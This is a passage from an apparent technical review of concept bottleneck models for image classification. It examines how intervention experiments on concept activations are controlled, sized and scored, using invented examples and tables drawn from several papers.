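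One way to make the comparison fairer is to let the LF-CBM spread its edits too. Uyterlinde and colleagues tried this with WordNet, but it did not help because the top-contributing concepts had no valid children there. For these concepts, the LF-CBM had to produce exactly the same curve with spreading as without it.

The trial shows that HypCBM's geometry can propose links between phrases that no dictionary contains, whereas WordNet lacks most of the phrases GPT-3 wrote and so cannot supply a usable hierarchy for them. It does not show whether HypCBM's curves were steeper because those links are good or because each edit removed more concepts. A simple control would suppress as many concepts in the LF-CBM as HypCBM's edit does, starting with those that contribute most to the mistake. If the gap between the two models' curves closed, the number of concepts removed would be enough to explain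 it. Switching off spreading in HypCBM for the whole test set would show how much of the gap comes from spreading.

### When the guarantee lapses

The derivation assumes that the class scores are a linear function of the activations. This assumption does not hold for Koh and colleagues' knee x-ray model, which uses a small three-layer network to predict an arthritis grade from its concepts. In such a network, the effect of one concept can depend on the others.

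Suppose a network's score for "server room" is $\max(0,\ a_1 + a_2 - 1)$, where $a_1$ is the activation of "electrical equipment" and $a_2$ that of "metal cabinets". With activations of 0.8 and 0.9, the score is 0.7. Removing either concept, or both, lowers it to zero. Multiplying each activation by its local slope gives estimated effects of 0.8 and 0.9, which overstates both and wrongly ranks one above the other. A top-contributing rule based on such estimates could pick a concept that matters little, so a large response to removing the chosen concept would be more informative here than in a linear model.

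The nonlinearity has this effect only if it comes after the concepts. Tapli and colleagues put it before them, in the part of the model that computes the activations. Accuracy on ImageNet100 was then roughly 25 percentage points lower with random strings as concepts than with relevant concepts, so the choice of concepts began to matter. But the final layer was still linear, so the response to suppressing a concept was as predictable as before. The same is true of HypCBM, whose angles and cut-off at zero also come before the final layer.

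Rescaling can also break the guarantee if it is repeated after each edit. Standardising with a fixed mean and standard deviation from the training set only changes the units. But a model might rescale each image's activations to the same total, and lowering one concept would then raise all the others. In the two-class example with the original four concepts, removing "floor" would raise the confidence in "server room" from 0.89 to 0.92, although neither class gives "floor" any weight.

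If a side path bypasses the concepts and adds its own class scores, as in the hybrid post-hoc model, the formula for the change in log-odds still holds, but the concepts alone no longer determine the starting log-odds. If the side path added 1 to the score for "server room", removing "electrical equipment" would leave the confidence in that class at 0.67, so the manual correction would no longer flip the prediction.

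## What random interventions rule out, and stronger controls

Automatically suppressing the top-contributing concept almost inevitably lowers confidence in the wrong class, so the random condition is needed for comparison. Uyterlinde and colleagues concluded from the random condition's flat curves that their results came from "targeted suppression rather than general activation reduction". The curves support this, but they can't show whether the targeted concepts mattered because of what they mean or how much weight they carry.

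### The logic of a negative control

A negative control repeats an experiment without the ingredient that supposedly causes the effect. If the effect remains, something else must be producing it. The ingredient was probably necessary if the effect disappears and nothing else changed, but if the control removed two things at once, we can't tell which of them mattered.

Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) dealt with an early version of this problem in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*. They introduced TCAV, which measures how much a concept matters to a network's recognition of a class. To define "striped", a user collects pictures of striped things and some random pictures. A linear classifier turns these into a concept vector, as in the post-hoc CBM. The TCAV score is the share of all the zebra pictures that would get a higher "zebra" score if their embeddings moved slightly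 in the "striped" direction.

This procedure produces a vector even if the "concept" pictures are chosen at random, and that vector can look important. If only a linear layer lies between the embedding and the class scores, a small step in a given direction changes the "zebra" score by the same amount for every picture, so even a meaningless vector gets a TCAV score of exactly 0 or 1. Kim and colleagues therefore trained each concept's vector many times, typically 500, with a new batch of random pictures each time. They tested whether the scores differed significantly from 0.5 and reported only the concepts that passed.

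Passing the test shows that a vector has a stable relation to the class, but not that its name is right. Kim and colleagues sorted pictures of stripes by their similarity to the vector for "CEO", and the top three were pinstripes, which they suggest reflects the suits and ties a CEO may wear. A vector like this may measure clothing more than occupation.

The random vectors in TCAV have no meaning because the pictures used to make them have nothing in common. The random condition in the HypCBM test instead suppresses a real concept, such as "a door", which is as meaningful as "electrical equipment". It differs from the other conditions only in how the concept is chosen, but this changes both the concept's relevance to the mistake and its contribution to the wrong class.

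Random choice is not always a negative control. When Shin and colleagues chose concepts at random, they replaced them with their true values, which should help. Yuksekgonul and colleagues used random pruning as a baseline in a study with 30 people.

### What a flat random curve shows

The random condition rules out both general fragility, in which any edit would upset the prediction, and the possibility that confidence falls simply because total activation is lower. In either case, random suppression would have worked about as well as targeted suppression.

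But neither explanation was very likely for these two models. In a linear layer, the effect of an edit depends on both how much activation the edit removes and how the concept's weights differ between classes. A flat random curve therefore mainly shows that most active concepts have little influence on the choice between classes, which is what the sparsity penalty encourages.

An average curve can also be flat because large effects cancel out. In the invented locker-room example, removing "electrical equipment" lowers the confidence in "server room", while removing "row of doors" raises it. To rule out fragility properly, the researchers would need to report how much predictions typically move in either direction, or how often a random edit changes the predicted class.

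### How the result depends on the pool

The strength of a random control depends on which concepts are in the pool. In the invented example, the confidence in "server room" starts at 0.89. Suppose a program removes one concept at random:

- If it draws only from the two concepts that support "server room", the average confidence afterwards is 0.60.
- If it draws from all four active concepts, the average is 0.76.
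- If the picture also activates 26 concepts with no weight for either class, and the program draws from all 30, the average is 0.87.

The last result would look like a flat curve, even though all three cases have the same weights for the original concepts and the same mistake. Adding irrelevant concepts to the pool is enough to make the targeted edits look unusually effective.

In *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models*, Shi, Yan and colleagues (2026) used a narrower pool than Uyterlinde and colleagues and got a very different result. Their model, MM-CBM, has one concept layer for images and another for text. The text layer turns a class name such as "barbershop" into activations for the same list of concepts, and these activations replace the class's weights. A concept's contribution is its image activation times its text activation, with negative activations set to zero. After rescaling,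 the five largest contributions add up to the class's score.

Shi and colleagues removed either the top-contributing concepts or the same number chosen at random from those that contributed positively to the prediction. They also ran the reverse test, keeping the chosen concepts and removing all the others. Unlike the HypCBM test, these tests included images the model had classified correctly. The table gives the percentage of images classified correctly after each edit. Without any edit, accuracy was 81.74% on ImageNet and 76.46% on CUB.

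| Dataset | Number of concepts | Top removed | Random removed | Only top kept | Only random kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 1 | 59.91 | 74.51 | 47.44 | 18.34 |
| ImageNet | 3 | 12.87 | 47.80 | 79.16 | 54.91 |
| ImageNet | 5 | 3.86 | 22.08 | 81.72 | 76.42 |
| CUB | 1 | 43.16 | 58.79 | 40.36 | 19.21 |
| CUB | 3 | 7.58 | 27.24 | 72.59 | 57.24 |
| CUB | 5 | 2.02 | 8.51 | 76.46 | 75.04 |

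Removing random concepts also reduced accuracy substantially. On ImageNet, removing one random concept lowered accuracy by 7 percentage points, a third of the drop from removing the top-contributing one. Removing three random concepts lowered it by 34 points, about half the drop from removing the top three.

Shi and colleagues explain that a prediction typically depends on only about ten concepts, so random choices often overlap with the top ones. If there are exactly ten, three random draws include at least one of the top three 71% of the time. If the researchers had instead drawn from the full ImageNet list of 4,751 concepts, only about one draw in 475 would have hit any of the ten, and random removal would have appeared to do nothing.

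Uyterlinde and colleagues drew from the active concepts, a pool between these extremes. They don't report how many of those concepts had any weight for the wrong class, so it is hard to say how demanding their control was.

The retention test complements the removal test by keeping only a few concepts and checking whether they are enough for the prediction. Removing a concept may have little effect if others carry the same evidence, even when that concept alone would have been enough. With only the top three concepts, MM-CBM kept nearly all of its accuracy on ImageNet, compared with about two thirds with three random ones.

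The result for the top five concepts is less informative because the scoring rule practically guarantees it. Keeping the five concepts that make up the predicted class's score keeps that class ahead, since the other classes' scores can only lose contributions. Accordingly, accuracy did not change on CUB and fell by 0.02 points on ImageNet.

Both tests show that the concepts with the largest contributions drive MM-CBM's predictions. Neither uses the concept names, so the results would be the same if someone had scrambled the names.

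### Shuffling the concept labels

Shi and colleagues also ran a permutation control, which does depend on whether the names match the activations. For each test image, they took the concepts labelled as present and raised the corresponding activations by a fixed amount. Accuracy rose from 81.74% to 87.06% on ImageNet and from 76.46% to 83.16% on CUB.

They then repeated the edits after shuffling which label belonged to which activation. A label for "red beak" might now raise the activation for "webbed feet". Each image kept the same number of labels, and the overall mix of common and rare labels stayed the same, so the edits were as numerous and as large as before. Over five shuffles, accuracy averaged 81.08% on ImageNet and 53.54% on CUB.

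This is a stronger control than suppressing one random concept, because it matches the whole edit in how many concepts change and by how much. It rules out the possibility that raising any set of activations would help, for instance by changing the balance between large and small ones. That explanation was more plausible for MM-CBM than for a purely linear model, because MM-CBM rescales its activations after an edit.

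The gap between correct and shuffled edits was 6 points on ImageNet and 30 on CUB. Most of the CUB gap comes from harm done by the shuffled edits, which lost 22.9 points compared with no edit, against only 0.7 on ImageNet. Correct edits gained similar amounts on both datasets, 6.7 points on CUB and 5.3 on ImageNet, so the larger gap doesn't show that the names fit the activations better on CUB.

The harm was probably greater on CUB because its classes are so alike. All 200 are birds, and they share 370 concepts, fewer than two per class, compared with nearly five per class on ImageNet. An edit that wrongly raises a beak colour may help several species that already had scores close to the top. On ImageNet, a wrongly raised concept will often support a class that was never likely to be predicted, such as "fire engine" for a picture of a dog. The removal test fits this explanation, since removing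 one random concept led to a drop of 18 points on CUB and 7 on ImageNet. The number of labels per image and the relative size of the edits may also have contributed, and Shi and colleagues did not test these explanations separately.

A more direct check suggests that the CUB names fit only moderately well. GPT-4o looked at two groups of images for each of 60 randomly chosen concepts, one with the highest activations and one picked at random. It identified the high-activation group for 77% of the concepts, compared with 50% by chance.

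In the three-way test, shuffling the concept names would affect only the manual condition, because the top-contributing and random conditions don't use them. So only the manual condition could provide evidence about what the concepts mean.

A permutation control for the manual condition would be easy to run. Suppose a picture has twelve active concepts, five of which are truly absent from it. The manual rule suppresses the strongest of those five. The control would label a random five of the twelve as absent and suppress the strongest of them. If absent concepts are as strong as the others on average, the two rules will choose concepts with similar contributions, and any difference in the results will come from whether the labels are correct. Otherwise, the experiment would need to match the contributions explicitly.

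### Matching on contribution

A matched control would use misclassified images in which two active concepts contribute almost equally to the wrong class, but only one is present in the picture. A program would suppress each concept separately and record how often the prediction becomes correct. Both edits would start from the same image and confidence, and remove about the same amount of support from the wrong class. In HypCBM, they would also have to spread to a similar number of other concepts.

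The invented example shows what such a test could reveal if the activation of "electrical equipment" is raised to 1.05, so that it contributes 3.15 to "server room", exactly as much as "metal cabinets". The confidence in "server room" is then 0.95. Removing the cabinets, which are in the picture, lowers it to 0.88, while removing the electrical equipment, which is not, lowers it to 0.43 and corrects the prediction.

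The edits differ because the cabinets also support "locker room", the right answer. Concepts that are present in an image might often support the right answer, since a picture of a locker room usually contains things found in locker rooms. The control would test whether the weights of real models follow this pattern.

Matching the two concepts on their contributions to every class would be uninformative, because in a linear layer, removing either one would then produce the same prediction, whatever was in the picture. A concept's meaning can't affect the prediction separately from the model's activations and weights. It is more useful to test whether a person who sees only the picture, not the weights, tends to choose edits that help.

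If intervening on concepts absent from the image corrected more predictions than intervening on equally strong concepts present in it, it would be worth paying someone to check the image. Otherwise, a program that ranked concepts by contribution might do just as well.

Neither Uyterlinde and colleagues nor Shi and colleagues ran such a control. The manual and top-contributing conditions come close, but nobody matched them. In any image, the manual concept contributes no more than the top one, so a steeper fall in the manual condition would suggest that it matters whether the concept is actually in the image. Uyterlinde and colleagues describe HypCBM's fall in the manual condition as the "sharpest", but they may be comparing it with the LF-CBM rather than with the other conditions. Even if they mean the other conditions, the fall might be sharper because the manual edits spread to more concepts,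 or because the manual condition left out images without an absent concept.

### When the labels give away the class

Even a well-matched control can mislead if the "true" concept labels contain the answer. Correcting a model's concepts might then improve its accuracy because the corrections describe the image accurately, or because they mention only concepts that point to the right class. Shuffling the corrections would remove both advantages, so it couldn't show which one caused the improvement.

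MM-CBM's concept labels depend on each image's true class. GPT-3.5 wrote a list of concepts for each class, and an object detector searched each training image only for concepts on the list for its true class. For a picture of a tench, a kind of fish, the detector might look for a net, a rod and bait. It would not label a sofa in the same picture unless "sofa" was on the tench list. The test images appear to have the same kind of labels, so the "correct" edits raised only concepts associated with the right answer.

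The class lists alone can have a large effect. In a separate analysis on ImageNet, Shi and colleagues removed every concept that was not on the true class's list. This raised accuracy from 81.91% to 86.46% without using any information about the individual picture. The gain of 4.6 points is nearly as large as the 5.3-point gain from raising the labelled concepts. They call this analysis diagnostic because it only works when the image's class is already known.

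The effect of knowing the class list depends on how the model was trained. It helped the version that Shi and colleagues used in this analysis and in their main intervention experiments. That version had learned to treat every concept off the class's list as absent. A second version ignored those concepts when it learned to score images, and removing them slightly lowered its accuracy, from 81.44% to 80.86%.

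The labels carry some information about the pictures. People who checked a sample agreed with 91% of the detector's positive labels. They also found that 73% of the concepts that were strongly active but not on the class's list were in the picture, so a missing label is poor evidence that a concept is absent.

The detector was much less reliable for phrases about actions and relations. In a test on 236 pairs of phrases, it accepted 97% of false descriptions that named the right objects, such as "a dog resting beside a frisbee" for a picture of a dog jumping to catch one. Its labels for such phrases therefore show little more than that the named objects are in the picture.

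Swapping labels between images of the same class could separate the two explanations. Each picture of a tench, for example, would get the labels of another tench picture. The edits would still indicate the right class but would no longer describe the particular picture. If accuracy rose as much as before, the benefit would come from the class information rather than from correcting the model's errors about the image. Another option would be to have the detector search every image for the full list of concepts, or at least for the concepts of both the predicted and true classes.

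On the usual version of CUB, swapping labels within a class would change nothing, because the majority vote already gives every bird of a species the same labels. Each correction can therefore help narrow down the species, and eight ideally chosen yes-or-no concepts would be enough to tell 200 species apart.

Shin and colleagues found that correcting every concept reduced the error on CUB to zero. On SkinCon, a set of skin-disease images with concept labels from medical experts, the error stayed at around 29%. The datasets differ in several ways, but experiments with synthetic data suggest that variation in concept values within a class is part of the reason. When Shin and colleagues increased this variation, corrections became less effective.

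They also give an example in which a "correction" makes the description of the picture less accurate. Most black terns in CUB have black underparts, but some have white ones, and the majority vote labels the underparts black for all of them. For the birds with white underparts, an intervention reduces the error only when it changes the underparts to black, which is false for those pictures. The prediction improves because the edit gives the model the typical description of the right species.

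MM-CBM's results on CUB do not have this problem, because its 370 concepts came from GPT-3.5 and the detector labelled each image separately. They have only the problem with class lists. HypCBM's manual condition would also have the class-list problem if Uyterlinde and colleagues used such lists to decide which concepts were absent.

Cagliyan, Ozdemir and colleagues (2026), in *Caption Bottleneck Models*, revealed the class more directly. Their model, CaBM, replaces the concept layer with text. An image-text model writes several captions for each picture, a filter deletes class names and broader category names, and a text classifier predicts the class from what remains. The researchers then find the most important phrases for each class by measuring how far the class's score falls when they erase a phrase from the captions of correctly classified training images.

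The "human intervention" experiment on CaBM used test images from the 20 classes that the model most often got wrong. The researchers added the top-ranked phrase for the true class to every caption and ran the classifier again. Accuracy rose by 12 to 14 percentage points on three datasets. On CUB, for example, it went from 41.7% to 55.5%.

This shows that the text classifier responds to an added phrase. But the procedure selects the phrase because it supports the right class, without checking whether it describes the picture. A person following the procedure would already need to know the right class. The gain is also partly circular, since the procedure ranks phrases by how strongly each one affects the score for its class.

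Cagliyan and colleagues report no control condition. A useful one would add the top phrase for a randomly chosen wrong class. If that moved predictions to the wrong class just as easily, the experiment would show that people can steer the model toward wrong answers as well as right ones. A second condition could add a phrase chosen by someone who had seen the picture but didn't know its class. That would be closer to real correction, and comparing its gain with that of the original intervention would show how much of the benefit depended on knowing the answer.

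### Why accuracy can't replace these controls

The models that Tapli and colleagues trained on random strings classified well even though their concepts meant nothing. A theorem in *VLG-CBM* shows how many random concepts are enough for this. It concerns a network whose embedding has $d$ numbers and a concept layer that computes $k$ random mixtures of them. Take any linear classifier with weights $w$ that works directly on the embedding. Let $E(k)$ be the average squared error of the best linear classifier on the random concepts when it tries to reproduce the original's scores. Then

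$$E(k) \le \lambda_{\max}\left(1-\frac{k}{d}\right)\lVert w\rVert_2^2 \quad \text{if } k<d, \qquad E(k)=0 \quad \text{if } k\ge d,$$

where $\lambda_{\max}$ is the variance of the embedding in the direction in which it varies most.

The error is zero at $k=d$ because $d$ independent mixtures of $d$ numbers are enough to recover the numbers. The final layer can undo the mixing and then apply the original weights. With half as many concepts as dimensions, the limit on the error is half its value with no concepts.

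Yan, Wang and colleagues (2023) found much the same in practice in *Learning Concise and Descriptive Attributes for Visual Recognition*. They used CLIP to score CUB's bird pictures against phrases made of one to five random English words. A linear classifier using 512 of these phrases was as accurate as one using 512 bird attributes written by GPT-3. Accuracy dropped only a little with 256 random phrases, but sharply with 64.

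Yan and colleagues also tried phrases that all described wings of different colours. These gave lower accuracy than random words when there were many concepts, probably because they were too similar to capture everything in the image, but higher accuracy when there were few. What the concepts mean therefore starts to affect accuracy when there are few of them, which is why *VLG-CBM* recommends comparing models at a fixed, small number of effective concepts.

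Every concept list in the three-way test has more concepts than HyCoCLIP's embeddings have dimensions. The embeddings have 512 dimensions, and the lists range from 613 concepts for CIFAR-100 to 2,950 for ImageNet. With that many random concepts, an unrestricted linear classifier could match the original network. The theorem does not cover HypCBM, whose activations are not linear, and the sparsity penalty makes the match harder for an LF-CBM.

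A model with random strings as concepts could reproduce both the flat curve for random interventions and the falling curve for top-contributing ones, if most of its active concepts had little weight. Only the manual intervention would fail, because a person can't judge whether a string like "hboxpfschan" is absent from an image.

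## The size and form of the edit, and how success is scored

When a person judges that a picture contains no electrical equipment, a program must convert that yes-or-no judgement into a number for the model's final layer. The program may lower the concept's activation slightly, set it to zero or make it strongly negative, and the prediction may change in one case but not in another. Whether the edit counts as a success also depends on the score used, and different scores can favour different edits.

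### Turning a judgement into a number

In the three-way test, Uyterlinde and colleagues subtract a growing amount $\Delta$ from the chosen activation. This shows how the prediction changes as $\Delta$ grows, but not how large a correction should be. HypCBM's activations are never negative, so zero is the natural place to stop. Below zero, the final layer receives a value that no image could produce, and a concept that supported a class starts to count against it.

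Setting the activation to zero avoids having to choose $\Delta$, but zero does not mean "absent" for standardised activations or logits. A logit expresses a probability $p$ as $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, so a logit of zero is a probability of 50%. If the model had given a concept a logit of −3, or a probability of about 5%, setting it to zero would increase the predicted probability that the concept is present.

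Replacing the activation with the true value works when the second stage accepts the same values as the labels, as in the knee x-ray model. It fails for logits, because certainty corresponds to plus or minus infinity. For the bird model, Koh and colleagues therefore set the logits to their 5th or 95th training percentile, a choice they call "ad-hoc". They also trained a version whose second stage takes probabilities, so that a person's answer can be entered as 0 or 1. Corrections worked better in this version, but its error before any correction was higher, at 22.4% instead of 19.9%.

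The percentile rule also depends on how common a concept is. The rarest attributes in the bird experiment belong to ten of the 200 species, or about 5% of the images. Even if the model scored every bird with such an attribute above every bird without it, the 95th percentile would fall at the boundary between the two groups. Correcting the attribute to "present" would then give it a borderline score. *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) still uses the rule, applying it to predicted probabilities.

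Hoffmann, Laguna and colleagues (2025), in *Post-hoc Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models*, compared several rules on CUB and found no single best one. For an ordinary CBM, the choice between setting probabilities to 0 or 1, to 0.05 or 0.95, or to the percentiles changed accuracy, averaged over the whole sequence of corrections, by less than one percentage point. But for one of their own models, which they had trained on simulated corrections close to 0 or 1, switching to the percentiles lowered the average from 97.1% to 90.4%. A correction works best if it resembles the values used in training.

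Adding an offset, as Shi and colleagues did with MM-CBM, keeps more of the model's information because it preserves the differences among the raised concepts. The offset still has to suit the scale of the activations, so they based it on $\delta$, the 90th percentile of the model's positive activations, which was 6.60 on ImageNet and 2.24 on CUB.

*Graph Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes a different kind of offset, called lazy intervention, that needs no concept labels. For each class, a program averages the concept scores of the correctly classified images and subtracts the average for the misclassified ones. It then adds this difference to the scores of every misclassified image of that class. Nobody checks what is in the picture, and the true class determines both which images to edit and what to add. A rise in accuracy would show that the model responds to shifting its concept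 scores towards those typical of the right class, which is much weaker than showing that a person could correct its concepts.

An edit can even work without a concept layer. Laguna, Marcinkevičs and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Concept Bottleneck Models*, train a probe $q$, a small model that predicts concepts from an ordinary network's internal activations $z$. Given corrected concepts $c'$, they search for new activations $z'$ that minimise

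$$\lambda\,\mathcal{L}^c(q(z'), c') + d(z, z').$$

The first term measures how far the probe's output on $z'$ is from the correction, and the second measures how far $z'$ is from the original. A larger $\lambda$ enforces the correction more strictly but changes the network's activations more, so $\lambda$ controls the size of the edit.

### Edits that change several concepts

A person's answer to one question can correct several concepts, so Koh and colleagues corrected all of a bird's wing-colour concepts together. Shin and colleagues compared this with correcting concepts one at a time, starting in both cases with the most uncertain predictions. Halving the error on CUB took 12 single concepts or 7 groups. CUB has 112 concepts in 28 groups, so 7 groups contain about 28 concepts. Correcting by group therefore changes more concepts for the same reduction in error, but it takes less effort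 if a person can settle a whole group with one answer.

Stochastic CBMs learn such links from data. *Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) introduced a model that treats the concept logits as draws from a multivariate normal distribution, with a mean for each concept and a covariance for each pair. If someone sets the logit of concept $j$ to $\eta'_j$, the expected logit of another concept $i$ changes from $\mu_i$ to

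$$\mu_i + \frac{\Sigma_{ij}}{\Sigma_{jj}}\,(\eta'_j - \mu_j),$$

where $\Sigma_{ij}$ is the covariance of the two concepts and $\Sigma_{jj}$ is the variance of the edited one.

The size of the edit now also affects neighbouring concepts. Suppose the model gives "electrical equipment" a probability of 0.8 and "circuit breaker" 0.6, and the ratio $\Sigma_{ij}/\Sigma_{jj}$ is 0.5. Setting "electrical equipment" to 0.05 lowers "circuit breaker" to about 0.15, while setting it to 0.001 lowers "circuit breaker" to about 0.02, even though both edits mark "electrical equipment" as absent. To limit this effect, the stochastic CBM includes a rule that moves the edited logit as far towards the correction as possible within the range that the predicted distribution makes plausible.

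This update can raise or lower any correlated concept, whereas HypCBM's spreading only suppresses narrower concepts. The update can therefore be wrong for unusual images, and it spreads a mistaken correction as readily as a valid one. The residual version also updates unnamed variables, so a user cannot inspect everything the edit changed.

*Improving Intervention Efficacy via Concept Realignment in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Singhi, Kim and colleagues, 2024) uses a small neural network instead of a normal distribution. After each correction, the network re-estimates the uncorrected concepts and leaves the user's values unchanged. On CUB, the model reached its highest accuracy, 93.9%, after about 16 corrections instead of 24. On a dataset of 50 animal classes, it reached 98% after 12 corrections instead of 19. The gain was smaller on CelebA, a dataset of celebrity faces, where accuracy stayed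 below 38% even with all eight concepts corrected.

These figures count the answers a person gives rather than the activations that change. As with HypCBM's spreading, they show that people have to do less work, but not that the model responds more strongly to a change of a given size.

### Hidden concepts are not absent

Some CUB photographs do not show every part of the bird, and researchers editing concepts often set those for the missing parts to zero. Shin and colleagues tested this practice only on images for which the model had predicted every concept correctly. Correcting these concepts should have changed nothing, but the error rose to more than seven times its original level as they edited more of them.

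To the final layer, a concept value of zero means that the bird lacks the property. Black terns have black wings, and a model may predict "black wings" from the rest of the bird even when the wings are out of view. This prediction counts as correct because the label describes the species. Setting the concept to zero removes valid evidence for "black tern" and makes the bird look like a species without black wings.

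Koh and colleagues avoided the problem by correcting a concept only when it was visible. An editing interface could do the same by offering "can't tell" as a third answer and leaving the model's value in place when a user chooses it. The manual condition also needs to distinguish unseen concepts from absent ones. If the labels record every unseen concept as absent, the program may suppress a concept that the model inferred correctly.

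### Larger edits and collateral damage

Shi and colleagues compared five edits to MM-CBM, using the same concept labels each time. Three added $0.5\delta$, $\delta$ or $2\delta$ to the activations of the labelled concepts. The fourth set the unlabelled concepts to zero and left the labelled ones unchanged. The fifth, binary replacement, set each labelled concept to 1 and all others to 0. They applied the edits to the whole test set, including images the model had classified correctly.

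In the table, "errors corrected" is the percentage of originally wrong predictions that became right, and "damage" (also called collateral damage) is the percentage of originally right predictions that became wrong.

| Edit | ImageNet accuracy | Errors corrected | Damage | CUB accuracy | Errors corrected | Damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.74 | – | – | 76.46 | – | – |
| Add $0.5\delta$ | 87.06 | 41.08 | 2.67 | 83.16 | 60.67 | 9.92 |
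| Add $\delta$ | 84.69 | 51.06 | 7.80 | 77.22 | 61.12 | 17.82 |
| Add $2\delta$ | 77.26 | 52.81 | 17.28 | 71.74 | 59.43 | 24.46 |
| Binary replacement | 49.41 | 45.71 | 49.76 | 58.64 | 54.44 | 40.07 |
| Zero the unlabelled | 50.73 | 26.96 | 43.96 | 52.50 | 12.03 | 35.04 |

On ImageNet, the largest offset corrected about 1,070 more errors than the smallest, but it also turned about 5,970 more correct predictions into errors. On CUB, the largest offset corrected no more errors than the smallest.

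Binary replacement is the extreme case of adding an offset. A small offset combines the labels with the model's original activations. Because MM-CBM rescales its activations after each edit, a larger offset gives the original activations less weight, until only the labels remain.

Shi and colleagues give three reasons why binary replacement does so badly. It removes the differences between strong and weak activations, it gives the model inputs unlike its training inputs, and it treats every undetected concept as absent, although the detector misses many. They conclude that the labels cannot replace the model's activations, but they don't conclude that those activations are meaningless. In the permutation control, the smallest offset helped only when the labels matched the right concepts, which supports their interpretation.

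Setting the unlabelled concepts to zero is the closest of the five to the manual condition, because it suppresses every concept not labelled as present. It was also the least successful at correcting errors. In their separate analysis, Shi and colleagues removed only the concepts that were not on the true class's list, and accuracy rose to 86.46%. The edit in the table also removes listed concepts that the detector did not find in the picture, and accuracy fell to 50.73%. Most of the harm therefore seems to come from removing concepts that fit the true class, whether the detector missed them or the picture lacked them.

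The manual condition suppresses one concept and its descendants rather than thousands of concepts at once, so it should do less damage. But it carries the same risk if its labels are incomplete.

### Scoring a single prediction

Suppose a model mistakes a locker room for a server room, with confidence 0.60 in "server room", 0.30 in "locker room" and 0.10 in "walk-in pantry". The table shows invented results for three possible edits.

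| Edit | Server room | Locker room | Walk-in pantry | Fall in wrong-class confidence | Fall in loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.55 | 0.40 | −0.18 |
| B | 0.42 | 0.48 | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.47 |
| C | 0.47 | 0.45 | 0.08 | 0.13 | 0.41 |

Edit A is best when scored by confidence in the original wrong class, the measure that Uyterlinde and colleagues plot in their response curves. But after edit A, the model predicts another wrong class, pantry, and is less confident in the true class than before. If any change of class counts as a success, A and B are equally good, but only B achieves a corrective flip, meaning a change to the true class.

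The last column comes from a measure that Laguna and colleagues call intervenability. It is the average amount by which an edit reduces the prediction loss:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\mathcal{L}(\hat{y}, y) - \mathcal{L}(\hat{y}', y)\right],$$

where $\hat{y}$ is the prediction before the edit, $\hat{y}'$ is the prediction after it and $y$ is the true class. With the usual loss for classification, the negative logarithm of the confidence in the true class, one image contributes $\log(p'_y/p_y)$. Edit A gets a negative score because it lowers the confidence in "locker room". Edit C scores almost as well as B, even though the prediction is still wrong.

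Intervenability therefore captures progress that a count of flips would miss, but a few very bad edits can dominate it. If an edit lowers the confidence in the true class from 0.9 to 0.0001 on one image, the loss rises by 9.1, which cancels out 19 corrections like B. The measure also depends on how the edits are chosen, and Laguna and colleagues allow that choice to depend even on the true class. A high value therefore reflects both the model and the editing procedure, so comparing two models is fair only if the procedure is the same.

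### Scoring repeated edits and their cost

Koh and colleagues plotted the model's error on the whole test set against the number of corrected concepts, and many later papers use the same kind of curve. The curves for different versions of a model can cross. For the knee x-rays, they trained the second stage of one version on true concept values and that of the others on predicted values. The version trained on true values did slightly worse than the others without corrections, but did best once all ten concepts were corrected. The better choice therefore depends on how many concepts a radiologist is willing to check.

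Some researchers summarise the curve by the area under it, but Singhi and colleagues warn that this figure saturates because the curves are flat for much of their length. On CUB, their method needed a third fewer corrections to reach the highest accuracy but increased the area by only 2%. The less useful model can also have the larger area. In one comparison by Hoffmann and colleagues, adding the covariances to a finished CBM gave a slightly larger area than training a stochastic CBM from scratch. But the model trained from scratch improved faster over the first few corrections, and Hoffmann and colleagues expect real users to make only a few.

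A rising curve also doesn't show that the concept-based model (CBM) was worth using. Skirzyński and colleagues therefore compare its accuracy after correction with that of an ordinary network. In one version of their robot task, correcting every concept raised a CBM's accuracy from 77.6% to 85.7%, but an ordinary network reached 88% without correction. The CBM's list of concepts did not cover some of the foot shapes in the test images.

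They also propose a score for the work saved when a model handles the easy cases and passes the rest to a person. The score is the share of cases the model handles minus the average share of concepts that people have to check. They tested it on models that classify pictures of completed Sudoku boards as valid or invalid. For one model on low-resolution pictures, checking every concept on the boards it had passed to a person raised the share it could handle from 40% to 66%. But the work saved fell from 40% to 27%, although the 27% varied widely between training runs.

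### Why testing only mistakes is not enough

The three-way test uses only misclassified images, so it can measure how many errors an edit corrects but not how many correct predictions it breaks. If the five edits to MM-CBM on ImageNet had been scored this way, the largest offset would have ranked first and the smallest fourth, behind even binary replacement. On the full test set, however, the smallest offset gave the highest accuracy, and the largest made the model less accurate than it was without any edit.

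If a model's accuracy before the edit is $A$, and the edit corrects a share $e$ of the errors and damages a share $d$ of the correct predictions, accuracy changes by

$$e(1-A) - dA.$$

The edit improves overall accuracy only if $e/d$ is greater than $A/(1-A)$, where $e$ is the share of errors corrected, $d$ is the share of correct predictions damaged, and $A$ is the model's accuracy before the edit. For MM-CBM on ImageNet, this threshold is about 4.5, so damaging 10% of the correct predictions would cancel out the benefit of correcting 45% of the errors. The threshold rises to 19 for a model that is 95% accurate, so more accurate models need more careful edits.

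Testing only difficult classes, as Cagliyan and colleagues did, makes success easier for the same reason. On CIFAR-100, their model's accuracy on the chosen images was 62.3%, so the threshold was only 1.7. An edit could pass this test and still lower accuracy across all 100 classes.

In the removal test on MM-CBM, losing the strongest concept cut ImageNet accuracy to 59.91%, which suggests how much damage the top-contributing rule could do. The removal must have made at least 27% of the correct predictions wrong, and more if it also corrected any errors. HypCBM may behave differently, and running the top-contributing rule on correctly classified images would be a simple test.

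The manual rule needs the same check, because a valid correction can also make a right answer wrong. A model may recognise a locker room partly because it detects a bench that is not there. Suppressing "bench" makes the description more accurate, but may change the prediction to "server room".

The more correct predictions people edit, the more damage they do, and the smaller the best edit becomes. Suppose users of MM-CBM edit every wrong ImageNet prediction and also some of the right ones, chosen at random. On Shi and colleagues' figures, adding $2\delta$ gives the highest accuracy if users edit fewer than about 4% of the right predictions. Adding $\delta$ is best between 4% and 43%, and adding $0.5\delta$ is best above that. A strong edit is therefore worth the risk only if people can tell which predictions are wrong.

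## Choosing the concept automatically

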